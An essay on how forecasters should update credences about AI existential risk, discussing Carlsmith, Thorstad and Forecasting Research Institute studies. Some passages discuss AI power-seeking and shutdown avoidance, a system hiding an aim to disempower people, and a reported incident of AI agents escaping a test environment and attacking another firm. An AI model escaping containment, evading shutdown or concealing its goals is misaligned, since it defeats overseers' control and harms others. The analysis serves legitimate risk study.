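Carlsmith's main example is about GPT-6, which didn't exist when he wrote (OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026). Suppose that in 2023 a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart" by her own standards. She puts the risk of a catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her credence in a catastrophe should therefore already be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

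She may never arrive at this number, because GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture. If someone asks her about a scary smart GPT-6, she might put the risk at 20%, which would make her total only 18%. But when she meets such a model, she will be frightened and will say 50%.

| | Chance | Risk as she will judge it then | Risk as she judges it from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | 80% | 50% | 20% |
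| GPT-6 is not scary smart | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | | 42% | 18% |

Carlsmith shows the conflict with a bet. A buyer offers someone $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. Beforehand, she thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so she agrees. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 but has to sell it for $30. By selling it back to her and adding a side bet on GPT-6, the buyer could make her lose money whatever happens, as in van Fraassen's bets on Table Hands.

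Nobody could collect on such a ticket after a real catastrophe, a difficulty Carlsmith sets aside. Even a guaranteed loss wouldn't show which of her two opinions is wrong. If her later 50% comes from panic, she should stay at 18%.

The example doesn't define "scary smart," so she can easily explain away whatever she feels. If she feels calm when the model appears, she can decide that it isn't scary smart after all. If she feels alarmed, she can decide that it is much scarier than the one she had in mind. To find out whether she misjudged the risk, she would have needed to write down beforehand what the model would have to do to count as scary smart.

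Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the argument for AI risk into six premises. He multiplied his probabilities for them and got about a 5% risk of a catastrophe by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI agents by then. Nearly all the risk comes from such systems, so his estimates implied about an 8% chance (5/65) of a catastrophe if they were developed. He soon noticed that he expected to be more worried than that when he was face to face with a machine that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument, reports that a year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he still gave advanced systems a 65% chance, that implies a risk of more than 15% once they exist.

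### Expecting more worry about an unlikely danger

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. A scientist who doesn't believe in God should expect to become slightly more confident of this each day that God doesn't appear in a tower of flames. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to be reassured. She might expect AI progress to stall, or researchers to learn to see what goes on inside the systems. If she secretly expects to become more and more worried, her estimate of the risk is probably too low. Carlsmith wishes he had questioned himself harder about this when he settled on 5%.

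He also describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A woman traveling down a river by boat is 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. She thinks a waterfall there would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%.

| What happens | Chance | Her credence in dying after one mile | Her credence after two miles |
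|---|---|---|---|
| A sign says there is no waterfall | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| No sign, and the waterfall is small | 72% | 10% | 0% |
| No sign, and the waterfall is big | 8% | 10% | She dies |

She will probably become more worried after a mile and then stop worrying altogether, even though she now thinks she will survive. This doesn't violate the rule about averages, since 0.8 × 10% is 8%, her current credence in dying. Her evidence doesn't mislead her on average either. In the cases where she survives, her average credence in dying after one mile is 0.072/0.92, or 7.8%, slightly lower than when she set out. Seeing the sign would lower her credence by eight points, but she probably won't see it, and its absence would raise her credence by two points.

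Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless may be in the same position. Under his own 2021 figures, Carlsmith could become gradually more worried, from 5% to 8%, as it became clear that people would develop advanced systems, but he could not expect to reach 15%. Similarly, if the woman in the boat sees no sign and jumps to 50%, the missing sign can't justify the jump, because she has already taken it into account. She needs further evidence about the size of the waterfall.

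The exception also requires that she can't hear a big waterfall from farther away than a small one. Carlsmith leaves open how closely AI resembles this case. Some dangerous systems might look harmless until it was too late, but others would give warning signs, and he thinks people should look hard for them. He objects to worriers who count every bad sign as support while dismissing good signs. If warning signs would raise their credence, the absence of warning signs has to lower it.

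### How far a skeptic's number can climb

Someone who trusts her later judgment can give at most a 1 in x chance that her credence will ever rise x-fold. Carlsmith applies this limit to an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put AI risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

| Later credence in a catastrophe | Highest chance, starting from 0.00002%, of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
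| 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose a man who puts the risk from AI at 0.00002% tries a new model and starts to feel that the risk might be 1%. If the model's abilities changed his mind, he should have thought there was less than a 1 in 50,000 chance that it would be so good. If he had thought such abilities more likely than not, seeing them could not justify an estimate above 0.00004%.

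The limit also applies to people who are waiting for an authority to speak. Say a woman puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 because no leading journal has published a good argument for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that this would take her above 1%, her credence should already be above 0.1%. She can't count the lack of an article as a reason for confidence while ignoring the chance that one will appear. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%.

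Carlsmith warns against using the limit to score points. He imagines a pest who demands that someone give the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰, and the pest accuses her of a ten-billion-fold update that she should have thought almost impossible. But she had no considered opinion to update and was making up numbers because the pest insisted on them. Carlsmith thinks estimates of AI risk are worth arguing about in a way that potato estimates aren't. Still, many of the very low numbers people give for AI risk may be closer to the potato case than they would admit. If so, a large later change shows that the first number meant little.

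### Thorstad's reasons for a low estimate

Thorstad's estimate was low mostly because of two of Carlsmith's six premises. He gave only a 0.1% chance that it would be much harder to build AI systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that people would still want to use, and a 0.5% chance that power-seeking systems would end up disempowering humanity completely. But he gave a 75% chance that powerful AI agents would be possible and affordable by 2070, which is higher than Carlsmith's 65%. So by his own figures, learning that such agents are feasible should raise his estimate only from 0.00002% to about 0.00003%.

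Thorstad (2026) makes his current case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Many people who worry about AI argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will try to get it. Thorstad answers that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds no good argument that they will want it that much.

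Thorstad examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which show roughly that under most ways of shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes, the agent would favor keeping its options open, and so favor not being shut down. He thinks we can learn little from this about any agent that has learned its values. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he isn't a robber.

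Thorstad also thinks that known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are too mild to show much. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. In Carlsmith's example, a smarter GPT-6 raises the risk from 10% to 50%, but Thorstad thinks a smarter model might lower it because it would understand better what people want. A skeptic who agrees with him can foresee great progress in AI without expecting to worry more later, and so has no added worry to account for now.

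Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but poorer evidence of how a more powerful system would act. As he notes, a system that aimed to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

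The limit on large changes still applies to what he might learn about AI systems' goals. He writes that no example so far comes close to the kind of failure a catastrophe would require. Suppose he thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing an example that would raise his credence in a catastrophe to 1%. His credence now would have to be at least 0.001%, fifty times his old number.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad gives a general argument for starting with very low probabilities. He points out that we can invent endless strong claims about the distant future, for instance that everyone will have to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of these claims exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. He thinks that anyone who gives such a claim 1% has to argue for it, and that the claim that AI poses a large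 and reducible risk in the near future lacks enough support. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of his targets, replies that he was only explaining that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to matter. He adds that endless carols are far less credible than the claim they were arguing about, that humanity faces high risks now but will be much safer later.

A low credence can rise a long way without any mistake in reasoning. Someone with a lottery ticket should be almost certain that she will lose, but a newspaper report can reasonably convince her within a minute that she has won, because she thought such a report equally unlikely. So someone who starts from Thorstad's default has to be almost certain that he will never see evidence that makes AI risk look serious to him. This is a bold prediction about the next few decades of AI research, and the number of rival claims one can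 invent doesn't support it.

Thorstad might refuse to give a number. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later called his own estimate "too generous" and doubted whether estimating AI risk made methodological sense. In a forum comment, Thorstad explains that he leaves his personal probabilities out of his academic papers because the papers' arguments don't justify any particular figure. That seems a good reason not to publish one. But someone who dismisses the risk in practice acts as if she were confident that nothing will make her worry later, and Carlsmith can ask her about that confidence without asking for a number.

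### Which later self to believe

Whether the woman in Carlsmith's example should be at 42% or 18% depends on whether the 50% she would give when frightened is a better estimate than the 20% she gives from a distance. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He usually trusts his future self more, because that self has seen more of what happened. But he makes an exception for a person with a flying phobia, who shouldn't raise her estimate of a crash now just because she knows she will think one much more likely once she is on the plane.

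Briggs's Qualified Reflection leads to the same conclusion, since the passenger doesn't expect to respond to her evidence properly. Suppose she now puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million but will put it at 5% once on board. She will be just as frightened on a safe flight as on a doomed one, so her fear is not evidence of a crash, and almost all of the 5% is expected error.

Fear of AI likewise isn't evidence of danger if any sufficiently clever machine would produce it, dangerous or not. Suppose instead that the woman's fear is a fairly good detector of danger. GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, and before trying it she puts the chance that it's dangerous at 20%. She thinks she has a 90% chance of feeling alarmed if it is dangerous and a 45% chance if it isn't. Feeling alarmed should raise her estimate to 33%, and feeling calm should lower it to about 4%. Weighted by how likely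 she is to have each reaction, these average to 20%, so she has no reason to change her estimate before she tries the model.

If she is certain to feel alarmed, she can't learn anything about the model from the alarm. It can still matter if it shows that she has been misjudging what she already knew. Carlsmith's argument depends on this, and he tries to support it with examples of his own gut feelings about AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he felt surprised when he used the latest ones. He also read about researchers who put 25 AI agents in a small simulated town, where the agents planned a Valentine's Day party, and it then felt more likely to him that he lives in a simulation. Yet a few months earlier, he would have been very confident that someone would soon run such an experiment.

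In each of these examples, at least one of his gut feelings was wrong, but the examples don't show which one. His feeling about simulations might have been too weak before he read the paper or too strong afterwards. It seems at least as likely that it was too strong afterwards, since the paper told him almost nothing new. If seeing something up close can make it feel more probable without adding evidence, he also has reason to distrust his reaction to a frightening model.

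Carlsmith also compares people who think about AI risk in the abstract with young men who go off to war. The men may know that trenches are horrible and that some of their friends will die, and still not grasp it until they get there. But they learn mostly how bad war is. Carlsmith would trust the soldier to know what a casualty means, though he says a journalist may have the accurate casualty count. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe seems more like the journalist's task. The woman may learn from her fear how much a 20% risk should matter to her, but that would not show that the risk is 50%.

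She may also become calmer. People get used to new machines quickly, and Carlsmith notes that when a computer does something they once thought would be alarming, it can seem ordinary because their surroundings haven't changed. He thinks she should take a calmer later self's view seriously too. It would be inconsistent for her to raise her credence now because she might later be more frightened, while dismissing any later calm as complacency.

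But the calm may come from both evidence and habit, which deserve different treatment. If a woman has used a model every day for a year and nothing terrible has happened, she has some evidence that it is safe. How much depends on whether a dangerous model would have given warning signs by then. Suppose she started with a 20% credence that the model was dangerous, and suppose a harmless model would give no warning signs. If half of all dangerous models would give some within a year, a quiet year should bring her down to 11%. If only a tenth of them would, it should bring her down to 18%. If she finds herself at 2%, most of the change is probably habit. How far she should trust a calm she foresees therefore depends on how well she can say what would have disturbed it.

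### Good days and bad days

Many people's worry about AI rises and falls without any news. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well. On others he can hardly remember the argument, and when he does, the idea that AI systems will secretly coordinate and then seize power all at once sounds oddly specific. If he expects to put the risk above 50% on many future days, then by the standards of a perfect Bayesian he shouldn't put it at 1% today.

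Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, neither a person's gloomy estimate of AI risk nor their cheerful one reflects everything they know. Carlsmith isn't sure what follows, and wonders whether the average of a person's estimates over time still has to obey the Bayesian limits.

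Averaging might help, as it did for the people who guessed twice about the world's airports, but it can also go wrong. Suppose a woman would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if she set aside two arguments. One multiplies the odds of catastrophe by six, and the other divides them by six. On days when she remembers only the alarming argument, her estimate is 40%, and when she remembers only the reassuring one, it is about 2%. The average is 21%, but if the arguments are independent, they cancel out and her estimate should be 10%. She would do better to write both down and consider them together.

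Grace's suggestion also affects which later selves a person should defer to. Suppose a woman knows that she will feel hopeless about AI next Tuesday because she is giving a talk about the worst scenarios. Her later self will have the same evidence but will be focusing on a different part of it, so she can disregard Tuesday's estimate of the risk. She should be equally careful about her estimate after a cheerful weekend.

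### Remembering only the conclusion

People also permanently forget the arguments behind their beliefs. Suppose a man spent several weeks studying AI risk in 2021 and concluded that the risk was about 1%. He now remembers the estimate but not his reasons for it. Sally could reasonably keep her belief about broccoli after forgetting where she read it, and he seems to be in the same position.

But unlike broccoli, AI has changed a good deal since 2021. He has to adjust his old conclusion to what he has learned since, which is hard without his reasons. He may have thought that there was a 2% chance that anyone would build powerful AI agents and a 50% chance that such agents would cause a catastrophe, or that the chances were 50% and 2%. Both give a 1% risk of catastrophe from such agents. Once people have built them, he should be at 50% if he reasoned in the first way and at 2% if he reasoned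 in the second.

If he can't remember which it was and thinks both equally likely, averaging would put him at 26%. That is probably too high, because someone who gave powerful AI agents a 2% chance was badly wrong about one part of the question and may have been wrong about the rest. Still, he has no good reason to stay at 1%. He also can't follow Elga's advice to ask what his earlier self would have said knowing what people know now, because the answer depends on reasoning he has forgotten.

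The man may also have rejected a different argument from the one people now make. If he was unconvinced by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), his old opinion was not about the theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. But he may have understood the question better after several weeks of study than he does now, so he shouldn't simply replace his old view with today's impression. He would do best to go through the arguments again, ideally with his old notes.

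Even a short note about an estimate can help its author reassess it later. Carlsmith could find his mistake because he had recorded the 65% as well as the 5%, and could see that together they implied 8%. He also recorded how little he trusted the 5%. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced his argument, describes it as his current, "highly-unstable" estimate. If he later came across the number alone, he might take it for a settled view.

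Carlsmith advises people whose old estimate now looks foolish to say "oops" and move to the right number at once. Suppose a man who used to put the risk at 0.00002% sees worrying signs and now thinks 20% is about right. Carlsmith says he shouldn't settle on something lower just because his old estimate gave him only a one in a million chance of ever reaching 20%. His old number was probably much too low, and he shouldn't protect it to stay consistent, though he should check whether his earlier self knew something he has forgotten. Carlsmith says the same to people who were nearly certain of a catastrophe and then see signs of hope.

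This agrees with Hedden's rule and not with conditionalization. But someone would also say "oops" if a demonstration had frightened him or he had caught his friends' mood. It helps to ask what the mistake was. Carlsmith's was that he had never compared his 8% with how he expected to feel about such powerful systems. The man who goes from one in five million to 20% may also find a mistake, such as having multiplied several small probabilities as though they were independent. If he can't find a mistake or any new evidence, he can wait a few weeks and see whether he still thinks 20% on an ordinary day.

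## How forecasts about AI have moved

Carlsmith found his mistake by comparing an estimate he had written down with how he expected to feel. Researchers can check other people more systematically by asking them beforehand how particular events would change their estimates of AI risk, then asking for new estimates once some of those events have happened.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, took the first of these steps in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "skeptics" included nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The eleven "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers or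 generalists who knew the subject well.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view, and helped suggest about 250 events that might change their minds. The researchers turned the most promising ones into 37 questions, nearly all of which will be settled by the end of 2030. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the risk if it did.

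The researchers calculated the remaining number, the risk if the event doesn't happen. One concerned participant, whom they call Yael, put the risk at 22.9%. She gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models by 2030, and said that if they did, she would put the risk at 30.5%. That accounts for 0.315 × 30.5, or 9.6, of her 22.9 points. The other 13.3 must come from the 68.5% chance that evaluators don't find such abilities, so in that case her estimate should be 13.3/0.685, or 19.4%. Because the researchers calculated this number from the others, everyone's answers automatically obey the rule that expected future credence equals present credence. The study therefore couldn't detect anyone breaking the rule in 2023, but it recorded what each participant ought to think later.

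The table gives median answers to six of the questions, with the concerned group's figure before the skeptics'.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own expensive AI system after the system seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 18% / 0.12% |
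| Three of five named safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| An AI system forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.2% | 21% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers spend at least a year in a declared war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 19% / 0.12% |

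The figures within a row don't always balance, since the medians can come from different people.

Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would infer that their peers had learned something important. But they wouldn't defer completely. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate only to 1%.

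Answering the question about evaluators would bring the two groups closer together than answering any other, but it would narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point on average. Most of that would come from concerned people becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. Yael can therefore predict that she will probably become less worried, though this gives her no reason to lower her estimate now.

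The skeptics' forecasts were so low that they couldn't consistently expect to raise them much. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that she will ever go above 1%. This limit is stricter than it looks, because the two groups disagreed partly about timing. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, whereas the concerned group expected this in 2045.

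Suppose a skeptic came to think that everything she expects over a thousand years will happen in this century. Her 30% for the thousand years includes outcomes other than existential catastrophe, such as a halving of the population, so assume that existential catastrophe accounts for only a tenth of it, or 3%. If her current estimate of existential catastrophe this century is 0.12%, she can give at most a 4% chance (0.12/3) that she will ever change her mind about timing in this way. A few years of surprising progress in AI might well change a person's mind like this.

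### Which events have happened

Most of the questions don't close until the end of 2030, but something similar to one of the events they cover may already have happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI firm that hosts models. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions the incident among recent warning signs.

In the question about developers disabling a system, hacking counts as power-seeking. OpenAI reported in August that it had moved to contain the agents after finding that they were probably responsible. People may disagree about whether this counts as trying to "disable or destroy" the system. If it does, the median concerned participant's forecast should now be 30% and the median skeptic's 0.2%.

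A skeptic might reply that the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so the incident is a mild example. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. Someone who expects AI to be harmless probably imagines a mild version of such an event, while someone who expects it to be dangerous imagines something worse. Each could then say that the incident was roughly what she had imagined.

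The break-in doesn't settle the question about evaluators, because METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would have to conclude that models can do all three things, including evading shutdown outside a test.

The answer to the question about five safety researchers seems to be heading toward "no." Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of the five, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That phrase isn't a probability, but it doesn't sound as if his estimate has halved. Three of the other four could still halve theirs by 2030.

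The contest between AI and superforecasters will take place in 2030. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional human forecasters beat bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and still outperform individual AI models.

Nobody appears to have published new estimates from the 22 participants, so we can't tell whether any of them changed their estimates as they said they would. The only recorded changes are from the project itself. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them explained that the response had exceeded even fairly high expectations, which is the right kind of reason to revise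 a forecast. Because all six had watched the same news, their moving in the same direction is less suspicious than it would be if their changes were independent.

### A debate that changed few minds

The Institute set up the project because an earlier one had ended in deadlock. In that earlier project, a tournament held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

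Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence. Aumann's theorem supports that claim for people who share a prior. The finding is less puzzling, they say, if people look for confirming evidence when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong soon. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

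Different starting points probably explain the disagreement better than misunderstanding does, since each side in the 2023 project could summarize the other's arguments much as that side would have. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. If their priors differed that much, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, and neither side necessarily reasoned badly. But someone who still holds her view after months of debate can't take that as a sign that it's right, since people on the other side kept theirs too.

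### Dates for the arrival of advanced AI

Forecasters have revised their dates for advanced AI more often than their estimates of its risk. The table gives the date by which each group thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Forecasters | Milestone | When they answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2061 |
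| | | 2022 | 2059 |
| | | 2023 | 2047 |
| | | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers | Before April 2026 | Late 2029 |
| | | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | The same | Before April 2026 | Early 2032 |
| | | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2025 | April 2027 |
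| | | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, when the answers were over 18 months old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The April figures for AI Futures, a small forecasting group, come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group published *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which its forecasters say their timelines have become slightly shorter again.

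The milestones differ so much that comparing one group's forecasts with another's tells us little about whether anyone changed her mind. Wording also affects the forecasts more than the passage of years does. In a single survey, researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, a gap of 56 years between milestones that sound nearly the same. The shift from 2047 to 2042 was only five years.

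The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives an 80% chance of that. So she gives roughly a 40% chance that they will agree by 2050, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. She is also predicting her colleagues' opinions, which are a good guide to whether AGI exists only if she would defer to them. The Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this type.

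### Why a date can slip every year

A perfectly consistent forecaster can keep predicting that advanced AI is the same number of years away, though people often make fun of such forecasts.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a certain kind of AI will arrive, however long she has already waited. The chance that it won't have arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years. At the start of 2025, her median date is therefore mid-2031. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2026, her median wait is still 6.6 years, so her median date moves to mid-2032.

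| Start of | Median date, if the AI hasn't arrived | Chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Mid-2031 | 47% |
| 2026 | Mid-2032 | 41% |
| 2027 | Mid-2033 | 34% |
| 2028 | Mid-2034 | 27% |

She could have said in 2025 that she would very probably push her date back, and she has made no mistake in doing so. Her median date isn't a martingale, even if we count the years in which the AI arrives. Each year there is a 90% chance that the date moves a year later and a 10% chance that the AI arrives about six years before it, so on average the date moves about three and a half months later.

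The rule about averages applies to the chance of a fixed event by a fixed date. At the start of 2025, she gives a 10% chance that the AI will arrive that year. If it does, her credence in arrival by the end of 2030 will rise to 100%. Otherwise it will drop to 41%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 41%, or 47%, her present credence.

If she instead moved her median to mid-2032 now because she expects to end up there, she would lower her credence in arrival by 2030 without having learned anything. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post that tracks how well-known forecasters have revised their dates, comes close to recommending this when it states that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." Bayesians can often predict the direction of their updates, as she does here.

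### Testing the forecasts against fixed dates

In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later. If the forecasters had started with a constant monthly chance of arrival and a median 20 months away, 11 months without an arrival would have moved the median 11 months later. Only the other five months or so would then need another explanation.

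The forecasters began with a 50% chance that the AI would arrive by April 2027. Assuming the same chance of arrival each month, this would have fallen to 27% by July 2026 just because the AI had not arrived. Their new median implies about 22%. A consistent forecaster would therefore have foreseen most of the drop if the AI had not arrived, and it balances the 32% chance that the AI would have arrived in the meantime. Some of the rest may be due to people joining or leaving the site.

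A forecast that moves earlier is more informative than one that moves later, because time passing without an arrival only pushes dates back. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between these gives about 40% by 2042. A year after that survey, the figure for 2042 was 50%. Someone who reasons well could easily go from 40% to 50%, so this step alone isn't evidence of a mistake. But every survey in the series has given an earlier date than the one before, so the estimated chance of arrival by any of these dates has kept rising.

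We could reasonably ask one person whose forecast moved like this why she hadn't seen it coming, but the survey's median could have moved without anyone changing her mind. AI Impacts invites whoever has recently published at leading conferences and journals, so its respondents change, and the new ones could have had shorter timelines. In the 2024 round, only about 10% of the people it invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

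Kokotajlo and Lifland are a better test, since each is one person forecasting one milestone. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo raised his probability of an automated coder by mid-2028 to 50%, and Lifland raised his for mid-2030 to 50%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that both moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Many other forecasters followed a similar pattern, moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026.

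Back-and-forth changes like these can be a sign of overreacting to news, but there are far too few forecasts here for the movement test to show it. The forecasters had also seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement is closer to one change of mind than to a dozen separate ones. It is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen the direction, since it reversed twice.

The cleanest data come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the same panelists the same question about 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how panelists spread their credence over a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9.

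| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expected level is a probability-weighted average, so the martingale rule applies to it, but the table doesn't show that anyone in 2025 expected their answer to rise. Nine months of unexpectedly rapid progress would raise most people's answers together, however well they reasoned. Among the panelists, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more, and 11% fell by more. A rise in each of the next several rounds would be much harder to explain as luck.

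### Whether forecasters could have seen it coming

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, which is better evidence that they could have foreseen some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems achieved gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over this and three tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%.

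Something similar happened on the panel in 2026. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. In April, the best model could do 80% of tasks that take 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Institute says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

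An expert who knows this record has a reason to raise her forecasts of test scores before the next result comes in. In Briggs's terms, she should expect her own estimates to be too low, and correct for it. She could also just continue the current trend, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than an algorithm that did this. The bias may be particular to AI, because the same people expected too much of green technology, predicting that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper in 2024 than it was.

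It's less clear how far this correction should extend to AI risk. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the experts' and the superforecasters' views of AI progress. After one result that the experts had given a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters a 9.7% chance, she should be about 72% confident in the experts' view. The experts were also more worried about extinction, so she may be tempted to move toward their view on that too.

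But the Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. The skeptics in the 2023 project had also said beforehand that many advances in AI's abilities would hardly change their estimates. The median skeptic would keep the risk at 0.12% whether or not AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Someone who thinks capable AI will probably be safe can admit to underestimating its progress and still keep a low estimate of the risk.

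### Estimates of the risk since the break-in

The largest recorded rise in estimates of the risk came well before the break-in. According to Portfolio, the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. About a quarter of respondents to the later survey put it at 25% or higher. A doubling like this wouldn't be surprising even from one careful forecaster, and the group of respondents changed between surveys.

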